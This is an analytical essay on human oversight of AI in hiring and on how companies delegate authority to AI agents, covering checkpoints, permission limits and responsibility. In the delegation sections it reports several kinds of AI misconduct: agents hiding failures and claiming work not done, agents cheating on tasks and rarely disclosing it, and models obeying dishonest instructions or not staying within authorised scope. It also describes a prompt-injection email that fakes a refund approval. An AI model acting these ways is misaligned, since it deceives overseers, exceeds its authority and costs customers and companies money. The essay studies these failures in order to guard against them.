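
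### When people add their own bias or correct the system's

Professionals followed advice much less closely in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they picked did well.

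A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both. It gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

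Without AI, the professionals' choices favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the advantage for women but not for Germans. With the generic system, the choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, despite the warning.

They didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the system throughout. Although they largely ignored the advice, it still reversed which sex they favoured, so a low rate of agreement with a system doesn't prove that its bias didn't affect their decisions.

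Before seeing any applicants, German professionals tended to say that they preferred Germans, and Italian professionals that they preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they used the fair system, the generic one or none, so giving people a fair system did not make their decisions fair. The fair system may not have been entirely neutral either, since it still used income, which can be a proxy for gender or nationality.

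Several differences could explain why these professionals followed advice less than Wilson and colleagues' participants. The professionals chose between applicants who were not equally qualified, money depended on their choice, and they had just stated their own preferences. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so it is unclear which mattered.

There is some evidence that recruiters can correct a system. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters made some lists by searching a database of CVs by hand, automatic matching produced others, and the rest combined the two methods. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. The study analysed gender bias, so it does not show whether the candidates were better. Recruiters may also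 have deliberated longest over jobs that attracted a more balanced set of applicants. Kaya works for the recruitment company Jobindex, though the result does not favour automatic matching.

### When AI interviews and people decide

An AI system can also collect the information and leave the recommendation to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this on about 70,000 people in the Philippines who had applied for customer service jobs. A recruitment company randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Everyone also took a standardised test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

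Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants assigned to a human interviewer and 9.73% of those assigned to an AI interviewer, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Those hired after AI interviews were no less productive. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the main comparison covers 53,660 applications, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

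The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to the job. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. They seem to have treated the AI interview as a different kind of evidence and weighed it against the rest, which is closer to judgement than accepting a recommendation. Nobody tested whether the new weighting improved their decisions.

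The company's recruiters misjudged how well the AI would do, despite their professional experience. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of them had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and about half had predicted that fewer of the people hired would stay.

Part of the improvement may have had little to do with AI. Recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews themselves but had taken no part in the AI-led ones, and they might also judge an interview differently if another person had conducted it. Reviewing the AI interviews took about twice as long, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

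The experiment had no group in which the AI made the final decision, so it cannot show what the recruiters' decisions added. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later they looked up the applicants' careers. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found work and how senior their jobs were.

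The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and clustered in the middle of the scale. Recruiters also tended to score later answers much like the first. The share of women on the AI tool's shortlists was over ten percentage points higher. These results are evidence against the common belief that people are better than AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, at least from a recording.

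A weakness of the study is that its measure of success, whether an applicant has a job and how senior it is, depends partly on other employers. Most of the largest American companies use the same tool, so its scores may partly predict what other users of the tool will decide. The study also did not observe how well people worked in their jobs.

Recorded interviews also led more applicants to drop out. The share who continued with their application was 45 percentage points lower among those who had to record their answers than among those who faced no interview, and 17 points lower among those whom a person interviewed live online. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. An employer might therefore get more accurate scores for a weaker set of applicants, and would have to decide whether that was worth it.

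### The objection that oversight protects bad tools

When a system is known to make biased or mistaken recommendations, a common response is to require a person to review them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them.

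Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. A public body can adopt a faulty tool it could not otherwise defend, because having a human reviewer makes the tool look safe. If the tool then treats somebody unjustly, the supplier and the public body can blame the reviewer. Green would require the public body to justify using the tool at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the tool.

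The hiring experiments support Green's first claim. The professionals who used the generic system knew about its bias and still followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. The European Commission (2025) concludes from that study that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green when they criticise rules that list overseers' duties without regard to whether overseers can perform them. His second claim, about institutions, is harder to test. It would take evidence that organisations adopt worse tools when they can promise human review, which experiments on individual decisions do not provide.

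Oversight can have purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of discrimination. Wilson and colleagues mention that people also argue for keeping a human involved because a person can adapt to the circumstances and give reasons that others can challenge. A rejected applicant may well want to put her case to somebody who has to answer for the decision, even if that person predicts no better than the system. A reviewer who approves the rejection without reading it provides none of these benefits.

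Another reply is that removing the reviewer would leave the faulty tool to decide alone, which Kaya's results suggest can be less fair. Green does not propose that, because he wants the evidence before the tool is in use. His argument is persuasive when an employer relies on review to remedy a known fault, such as a retention model's tendency to flag mostly older staff. The employer should repair that model or stop using it. His argument is weaker against review that gives applicants and employees somebody to appeal to, provided the reviewer can change the outcome.

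### What might make the judgement real

People who want reviewers to do more than approve an AI system's recommendation usually suggest that reviewers form their own view before seeing it. Research on anchoring supports this, but neither hiring experiment tested it. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment made one set of choices without AI, but about different candidates from those they assessed with it. Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

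A reviewer also needs information that the system lacks. Garber and colleagues' work on off-switches makes a strong theoretical case for this. Gaudeul and colleagues gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals had little to add except their preferences, and most lost money by departing from the advice. In interviews afterwards, some said that they could assess softer qualities better than a system. Avery and colleagues' results suggest that employers should check such claims. A manager has a better reason to depart from the advice if she knows something that isn't in any record, such as that a flagged employee has just asked for a transfer to be near his parents.

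The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mostly indirect. Kaya found only a correlation between deliberation and fairness, and Wilson and colleagues gave every participant the same four minutes, so their experiment did not test the effect of more time. Recruiters' scores change over the working day, which suggests that timing matters too, much as developers approve agents' commands less carefully late in a session. An employer could cheaply test the effect of more time by giving randomly chosen reviewers half as many cases.

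The evidence on authority to disagree without penalty comes from what people report. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A recruiter who has to justify every disagreement, but no agreement, will probably disagree less, though none of these experiments varied the penalty.

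The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right. Feedback on outcomes can mislead, however, when the decision itself affects the outcome. Suppose the appliance company pays all 148 flagged employees, and this retains one in four of those who would otherwise have left. A year later, 106 of them are still there. A manager may conclude that the payments were very successful, although 92 of the 106 would have stayed anyway. Similarly, an employer sees how the people it hired perform but rarely learns whether those it rejected would have done better. Useful feedback therefore requires a comparison group, such as flagged employees who received no payment.

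### Whether AI could supply the judgement

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can judge. They justified this in 2018 by saying that an AI system had no way to work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. Their distinction between prediction and judgement still holds without this assumption, because a system could also try to predict the judgement.

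Past decisions contain a lot of information about what people value. Suppose the company's managers have always offered the €5,000 when an employee's risk of leaving was above 33% and never when it was below. An analyst could infer from that alone that they valued the payment's effect on someone otherwise certain to leave at about €15,000. With enough such records, a model could learn how managers weigh money against experience or the needs of a team, and apply the same weights to new cases.

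Gaudeul and colleagues' results suggest that people's trade-offs are at least partly predictable. Each professional rated the importance of gender, age, education and other characteristics and said which type of applicant they preferred, and these answers helped predict their later choices. The test was modest, since it involved only a few listed characteristics and strangers doing sums. Predicting what a manager would give up to keep a difficult but brilliant engineer is much harder. Still, the results count against the idea that people's values are hidden from any outside observer.

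A model that accurately predicts managers' choices will also learn their prejudices, such as rating day-shift workers above night-shift workers. Someone has to decide which past choices reflect the company's values and which it regrets. An AI system could propose an answer, perhaps a good one, but more records of the same choices would not show whether it was right.

Some questions also have no past decisions to learn from. The appliance company's employees handed over their data for payroll and shift planning, and the company may never have considered whether it should use that data to predict resignations. A model might accurately forecast how the staff would vote on that, but the company would still have to ask them if it wanted their consent.

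## Deciding which work to delegate and on what terms

Once a company knows what it values and has asked for its staff's consent where needed, it has to decide how much work its agent may do alone. Giving the agent refund steps such as finding the order and drafting the letter only divides up the task. Letting it pay the refund also gives it authority to spend the company's money.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind treat this transfer of authority as an essential part of delegation and argue that whoever transfers authority must also settle who is responsible for its use. If an agent pays €140 to a fraudster and nobody at the company was assigned to look for fraud, the company transferred authority without assigning responsibility.

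### Six properties of a task

The paper lists eleven characteristics of tasks. Six of them matter most when a company decides how much authority to hand over:

- *Criticality* is how much harm a failure would do.
- *Uncertainty* is how unclear the situation, the inputs or the chances of success are.
- *Verifiability* is how easily and cheaply somebody can check the result.
- *Reversibility* is how far the company can undo the effects.
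- *Subjectivity* is how far success depends on preference rather than fact.
- *Contextuality* is how much background the work requires, and how sensitive that background is.

Adding up scores for these properties would be misleading, because one can make up for another. Translating an oven's safety manual is critical, since a mistake could cause a fire, but a second translator can check the text before it goes to print. The hardest tasks to delegate are those with high stakes and results that nobody can check in time or undo.

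When a result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, Tomašev and his co-authors propose splitting the task further until each part can be checked with an available method. They call this *contract-first decomposition*. It works well for calculations and records, but less well for a decision about what matters most, which is just as hard to check on its own. Splitting can also hide problems that appear only in the whole, such as the secretary agent's tendency to turn away students.

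### Three tasks compared

Suppose the company is considering its agent for three jobs: summarising the comments in the staff survey, paying refunds of up to €150, and selecting 20 of its 100 warehouse staff for redundancy.

| | Survey comments | Refunds up to €150 | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low, except for reports of danger | Low for each refund | High |
| Uncertainty | Moderate | Low for ordinary orders | High |
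| Verifiability | Good, by sorting a sample by hand | Good, by checking the order | Poor |
| Reversibility | High until the board reads the summary | Partial | Low |
| Subjectivity | Moderate | Low | High |
| Contextuality | Moderate, as comments can identify people | Low | High and sensitive |

The terms below would suit these properties, though another company might reasonably choose different ones.

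| The agent | Survey comments | Refunds up to €150 | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | Comments without names | The customer's orders, payments and messages | Job descriptions, dates of service and the marks managers have given |
| May recommend | Themes | Whether to pay larger refunds | Corrections to inconsistent marks |
| May prepare | A draft summary with examples | Letters to customers | Severance calculations and a comparison of possible criteria |
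| May execute | Nothing outside the HR team's folder | Payments up to €150 each and €5,000 a day | Nothing |
| Must escalate | Any report of danger or harassment | Injuries, suspected fraud and missing orders | Missing or conflicting records |
| Can be stopped by | The HR analyst | Any clerk, or the finance department | The HR director, before any letter goes out |

The agent can do nearly all of the work on the survey, because its draft changes nothing until a person passes it on. The main danger is that the agent will fail to recognise an urgent comment, so the analyst has to search for urgent comments separately.

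The refund job needs both the €150 limit on each payment and the €5,000 daily limit, because an agent that misreads the refund policy may apply the same mistake to everyone. If it wrongly paid €140 to 400 customers overnight, the company would lose €56,000 without any payment exceeding the €150 limit. The daily limit reduces that loss to €5,000. The company can easily pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, but it will struggle to get money back from customers.

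Redundancy selection is different because the company will never learn how the 20 people it dismissed would have performed. It can offer them their jobs back, but by then some will have moved away or lost trust in the company. The choice also depends on how much weight to give experience, recent performance and the skills the warehouse will need. Checking the agent's arithmetic would not show whether those weights were right.

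These terms stop the agent from ranking the warehouse staff, because managers who see a ranking first are likely to follow it. One argument for allowing a ranking is that managers have prejudices too, and that Avery and colleagues found AI scores better than recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers. But their study could look up what happened to the applicants a year later, and the company will have nothing comparable for the people it dismisses. It can still get some of the benefit if managers first mark each person against criteria they have published and the agent then points out inconsistencies, such as different attendance marks for two people with identical records.

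### Ideas from human organisations

*Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows several ideas from research on how companies delegate to people. One is the *span of control*, the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. This number depends on the work and on how much the organisation will pay for reliability. One person might supervise many AI agents that handle refunds, but only one or two that prepare redundancy papers. An agent that coordinates other agents also has a limited span of control, and can become a bottleneck.

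In aviation, an *authority gradient* is a gap in status, skill or experience so large that it hinders communication. A captain may overestimate what a junior co-pilot knows, and the co-pilot may not dare to question the captain. Similarly, an AI agent may carry out a vague request without objecting because training has made it eager to please. The gradient can also run the other way, as when a clerk assumes that a far more knowledgeable agent must have a good reason for an odd refund.

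The *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about whether they are right. An employee's zone is usually fairly wide, which makes offices workable. A model's zone depends on its safety training and standing instructions, and the model tends to comply with any request that does not clearly break them. The paper recommends building agents that notice when a permitted request is still ambiguous enough to query. For example, a refund agent told to "close all cases older than 30 days" should ask whether that includes customers who are still waiting for an answer. An agent that queried every request would be useless, so the developer has to decide how ambiguous a request must be before the agent queries it.

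### When one agent delegates to another

A wide zone of indifference does more damage when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose the head of customer service tells one agent to clear the backlog by Friday. That agent tells a second to reduce the number of open cases, and the second tells a third to close any case with no message in the past week. Each agent does what the previous one asked, but the third closes the cases of customers who are waiting patiently for a reply. If each hand-over kept the original meaning 95% of the time, five in a row would keep it only about 77% of the time.

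Permissions should narrow at each step in a chain of delegation. An agent that may read all orders and pay refunds should give a translation agent only the letter it has to translate, so that a fault in the translation agent or an attack on it cannot expose the company's money. Narrow permissions also help against the *confused deputy* attack, in which an outsider tricks a system into misusing its valid access. For example, a customer might write in an email that head office has approved a €5,000 refund, hoping that the agent will treat the sentence as an instruction.

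The person at the start of a delegation chain cannot realistically inspect every agent in it. Tomašev and his co-authors propose that each agent check the agent it delegated to and pass a signed report back up the chain. They also propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so a company or an insurer would have to cover any liability it takes on.

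A signature on a report proves who sent it, but the report may still be false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents on tasks that their environment prevented them from completing. All of them tended to hide failures or claim work they had not done, although the instructions were harmless and did not encourage lying. The models are now old, but the company should still check a few results directly at the far end of the chain, for instance by asking the bank whether a refund went out.

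### Where the comparison with employees fails

An AI agent needs more detailed instructions than a clerk because it lacks the unwritten knowledge of the company that a clerk picks up from colleagues. It also has no career to lose, whereas a clerk who gives her friends improper refunds risks her job and her reference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests substitutes for that risk, such as public records of each agent's performance and deposits that the agent forfeits for bad work. These would put pressure on the business that owns or supplies the agent, because that business wants future customers. This pressure could be useful, but it works more slowly than a clerk's fear of dismissal.

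Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten clerks each have a 5% chance of misreading a new refund policy. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong and practically no chance that all ten do. If ten copies of one model have the same chance of error, all ten might get it wrong 5% of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if one clerk is handling refunds oddly, colleagues will probably notice.

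Copies of the same AI model can behave uniformly. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents running seven models into 420 teams and gave them an opportunity to cheat. All 180 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, while none of the 360 running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Other models were less predictable. The most easily influenced was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose agents cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% of the time with a dishonest one. A company that hires 180 people can expect a mixture of honest and dishonest ones, but if it deploys 180 agents running the same model, its choice of model may decide how all of them behave.

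### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation can also change how the person delegating behaves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a common test of honesty. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

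In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program, in one of three ways, to report them. In the second, which had 801 participants, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both studies.

| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each roll | About 95% |
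| Through rules | Choose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choose one of three sets of examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by moral discomfort. Someone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to admit to herself that she is lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares this kind of delegation to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting it oneself.

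The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted every setting except "maximize accuracy" as cheating, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but careless use of the dial would have raised those too. A person might also have chosen a middle setting as a compromise without realising that it would lead to false reports. The stakes were only a few cents. Still, the drop in honesty when people wrote explicit rules is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

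The team separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now instruct agents. About a quarter of the 390 people who wrote instructions said they had asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. It is not clear that participants in the die-roll task asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. The requests could be indirect. Scientific American reports that one participant told the agent to do the right thing and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

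The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents followed dishonest instructions. Another 975 people acted as agents and received extra pay for following their instructions. When told to be completely dishonest, many refused and reported honestly. A second comparison used a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied fully with about 25–40% of completely dishonest instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* gives the models' range as 58% to 98%.

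Warnings helped to varying degrees. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting the die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. A company can copy this by putting a specific prohibition next to the task instead of relying on a statement of its values. But it has to anticipate the kind of cheating it wants to forbid, and no set of instructions covers every case.

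The tax task was the team's own conceptual replication. Later studies with newer models tested instead whether agents cheat when nobody has asked them to. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine agents and found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the task often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. An agent that rarely cheated at one kind of task could cheat often at another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of the 264 cases of cheating. Pressure appeared to make cheating more likely, although the estimate was imprecise.

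These results are a reason to be careful with broad goals. A manager who tells the complaints agent to cut refund costs by 20% never has to tell it to reject valid claims. She may not even want it to, but rejecting them would help meet the goal, and the agent may not tell her how it cut costs. The company could require her to add a rule, such as paying every valid claim within five days. If she then wants the agent to reject valid claims, she has to write that down, where a colleague can read it.

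### What makes a checkpoint effective

A rule that an agent might ignore needs a check to enforce it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists four requirements for such a check: a boundary of authority, scrutiny matched to the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop the action before it takes effect.

The boundary has to cover what the agent has permission to do, which is often less than what its passwords make possible. Access to a shared calendar, for instance, does not give it authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. Telling the agent where the boundary lies may not be enough. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) relayed that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.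 GPT-6.2 Astra has since appeared in Hong's tests for Epoch AI, but those measured the quality of its work, not whether it kept to its limits. Where it can, a company should build the boundary into the systems around the agent, like the €150 cap in the payment system.

To match checks to risk, an organisation mostly has to decide which steps need them. An agent filling in a long web form needs approval just before it submits the form, not for every click. Deleting a record needs a check, but reading one may not.

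A checker, whether human or AI, needs an independent basis for judgement, meaning evidence other than the agent's own account. A clerk who sees only the summary "customer eligible for refund" can do little except agree. She also needs to see the order, the payment and the customer's message.

Finally, the check has to come before the action and determine whether it goes ahead. If the clerk reviews refunds the morning after the bank has sent them, she can only record mistakes. In a booking system, the agent should show the traveller the exact itinerary, final price, names and cancellation terms before it buys the ticket, because she can't judge the purchase from "shall I proceed?" alone. The system must also hold the purchase until she answers, and cancel it if she says no.

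To see how often such details are public, Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other sources about agents.

| Clearly described | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 |
| Records of what it does | 37 |
| Where checkpoints fall | 6 |
| An independent checker | 4 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How to challenge an action | 1 |

Many more sources mentioned these safeguards vaguely, and the companies behind them may have controls they do not publish. The researchers also chose detailed sources, and one person did most of the coding. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how well real deployments work. Buyers can still take it as a warning that a supplier's documents may describe an agent's abilities in detail but barely cover when anyone can stop it. No one has tested the four conditions in an experiment either. Shi and DiFranzo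 suggest varying the timing and content of checkpoints and counting the errors that people catch.

### The case against tight terms

Every check costs time and money, and some cost more than they save. Let c be the cost of checking one refund, q the share of refunds the agent gets wrong, and d the share of wrong refunds that the clerk catches. If a wrong refund loses its full value and the clerk never stops a valid one, checking is worthwhile only for refunds above

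c / (q × d).

The figures below are invented, apart from the 13.6%, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

| | Cost of a check | Agent's errors | Errors the clerk catches | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €3 | 2.5% | 80% | €150 |
| Delay costs another €1 in goodwill | €4 | 2.5% | 80% | €200 |
| The agent improves | €3 | 0.5% | 80% | €750 |
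| The clerk hardly looks | €3 | 2.5% | 13.6% | about €880 |

A limit that makes sense today can therefore be much too low after the agent improves. If the company keeps the limit at €150, customers will wait while clerks spend time approving refunds that are nearly always right. But the calculation leaves out people who adapt to the limit. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays up to €750 without a check, it will receive many claims just under that amount, and its error rate will rise above 0.5%.

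Formal terms also add work, because somebody has to write and negotiate them and verify the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that delegators should skip most of this for short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results. It also notes that for critical work, monitoring an agent closely can cost more than giving the job to a person.

Some evidence suggests that people already give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually allowing more of what the models could already do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between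 August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more, and the staff may have learned to give better instructions over those months. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A long turn shows that a user let the agent continue, not that the result was good. Even if the agents could handle more work, a user who cannot tell which results are wrong may be sensible not to delegate more.

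The better argument for looser terms is that few actions need tight ones. Anthropic studied a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software, where people can undo a lot. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a week would need careful approval for about 80. A person can read 80 requests properly if something reliably picks out the right ones.

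A company can also start with tight terms and loosen them as the agent builds a record. If a clerk thoroughly checks 300 refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she would have to check about 3,000 and again find no errors. The record applies only to similar work, so hundreds of correct €20 refunds are weak evidence that the agent will handle €500 ones correctly. The record also may not apply to a new model. On matched tasks in *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than the older GPT-5. When the supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the company should return to the lower limit until the new model has its own record.

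## Who is responsible when delegated work goes wrong

Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, and the head of customer service decides not to test it again. The new model sometimes swaps the day and the month when reading invoices. As a result, the agent treats a customer's guarantee as expired when it has months left, and recommends refusing her a €600 refund. A clerk with 200 recommendations to review that day approves the refusal, and the customer pays for a new oven herself.

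Asking who is responsible for this can mean four different things.

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who caused it? | The agent misread the date, the developer supplied the faulty model, the manager did not test it, and the clerk approved the refusal |
| Who is to blame? | Mainly the manager, who skipped the test and gave the clerk just over two minutes per case |
| Who has to explain it? | The company, probably through the manager |
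| Who has to pay? | The company, which might recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it |

Small changes to the story would shift the blame. If the developer had known about the fault and said nothing, most of the blame would fall on the developer. If the clerk had only 20 cases and approved the refusal unread because she wanted to go home, she would deserve much of it. In both versions the company would still owe the customer €600 and an explanation, even if it deserved no blame.

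### The responsibility gap

Now suppose everybody was careful. The developer tested the new model on thousands of invoices, the manager tested it again, and the clerk had time to read each case. The agent still recommended refusing a valid claim because of a combination of details nobody had seen before, and the clerk had no way to spot the error. The customer has lost €600, but it seems unfair to blame anyone.

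The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it and had some control over it. A learning machine develops its behaviour from experience, so its maker cannot fully predict what it will do and its user cannot control each step. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. He was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Most current agents run on models whose training has ended, but their developers cannot fully predict what they will do either.

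One reply is that the organisation is responsible because it chose to use the system. A shop that hires out ladders without inspecting them cannot know which one will break, yet people would rightly blame it for the accident. This argument is strong when the organisation was careless, but weaker when it tested the system properly and the remaining risk was worth taking.

Organisations can decide in advance who will explain an AI agent's mistakes and set aside money to pay for them, but they cannot assign blame this way. If a manager signs a form accepting responsibility for every error, she will have to explain even the errors that nobody could have prevented, but they will not be her fault.

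Many apparent gaps in responsibility arise simply because nobody decided whose job it was to test the agent or answer complaints. The remaining cases, in which nobody deserves blame, are fewer and may be acceptable, since people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. But a company may call a failure unforeseeable when it never looked for it, so it should have to show what it tested and what it knew.

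### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for keeping people responsible for what a machine does. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons.

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, as in the earlier test of the complaints agent. The second, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

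The refund agent could fail the tracing condition even though several competent people work with it. An engineer at the developer knows how the model reads dates but has never seen the company's guarantee terms, and the clerk knows only the terms. The manager knows she is in charge of the agent but understands neither the terms nor how it reads dates. The company could meet the condition by having her learn about the agent's known weaknesses and test it on the company's own invoices before she puts it to work.

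Meaningful human control does not require anyone to approve individual actions. An agent can be under such control while it works alone overnight, and having a clerk approve every step does not guarantee it.

The difficulty with tracing is deciding how much a person has to understand. Nobody fully understands how a large model arrives at its outputs, so a strict standard would rule out every current agent. If a half-hour briefing were enough, almost any manager would qualify. A sensible standard for the refund agent might be that the manager knows what kinds of mistakes it makes, roughly how often, and how to stop the agent.

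### Having to answer without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap by separating the duty to explain from blame. Under their position, *strict moral answerability*, a principal must answer for harm her agent does within the area her role requires her to protect, even if she did nothing wrong. They borrow "strict" from law, where a strict offence does not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

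Suppose the research-group head's secretary agent turns away students for several weeks, and one of them asks the head why. She might *justify* this by showing that a funder's deadline had to come first. She might *excuse* it by admitting that her instructions should have mentioned students but explaining why she could not reasonably have known this. She could also show that the matter fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause the harm. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

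The student is entitled to an answer because the head's role includes protecting the student's interests, and this holds even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. Replying that "the system decided" is therefore inadequate, even when it is accurate.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. If the head could not have foreseen a particular leak, she had no reason at the time to prevent it. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, before the agent began. His reply seems right for someone who chose to use an agent and wrote its instructions, but less convincing for an employee whose company forced the agent on her and gave her no time to set it up. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer or a funder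 may restrict what a principal can write, and such restrictions seem to reduce what she should answer for.

Who has to answer also depends on what failed. If the instructions left out something important, or nobody read the logs, the principal answers and may deserve blame. If the instructions were adequate but the system could not represent them properly or did not follow them, the provider answers, though the principal may still have to as well. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide, so each party owes a full explanation. They expect the practical problem will more often be deciding who should answer first than finding someone to answer.

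One objection is that this makes responsibility a matter of luck. Suppose the heads of two research groups give their AI agents identical instructions. One group receives an unusual email, and its agent leaks a manuscript. The other group never gets such an email. The two heads were equally careful, but only one has to face an angry collaborator. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people's judgement of someone depends on things outside her control.

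Baum and colleagues reply that both heads had the same duty to take precautions, and that bad luck does not prove the instructions were inadequate. They also think that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This protects the unlucky head if people don't treat a request for an explanation as an accusation. But a public demand to explain a leak could harm her career before she has replied. A university could reduce the difference between lucky and unlucky heads by also asking some heads to explain their instructions when nothing has gone wrong.

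The account has two gaps that matter to companies. It does not establish who should pay for the harm, and it covers only one person supervising her own agents. Baum and colleagues do not extend it to shared supervision or to institutions acting as the principal, and the appliance company's case involves both.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

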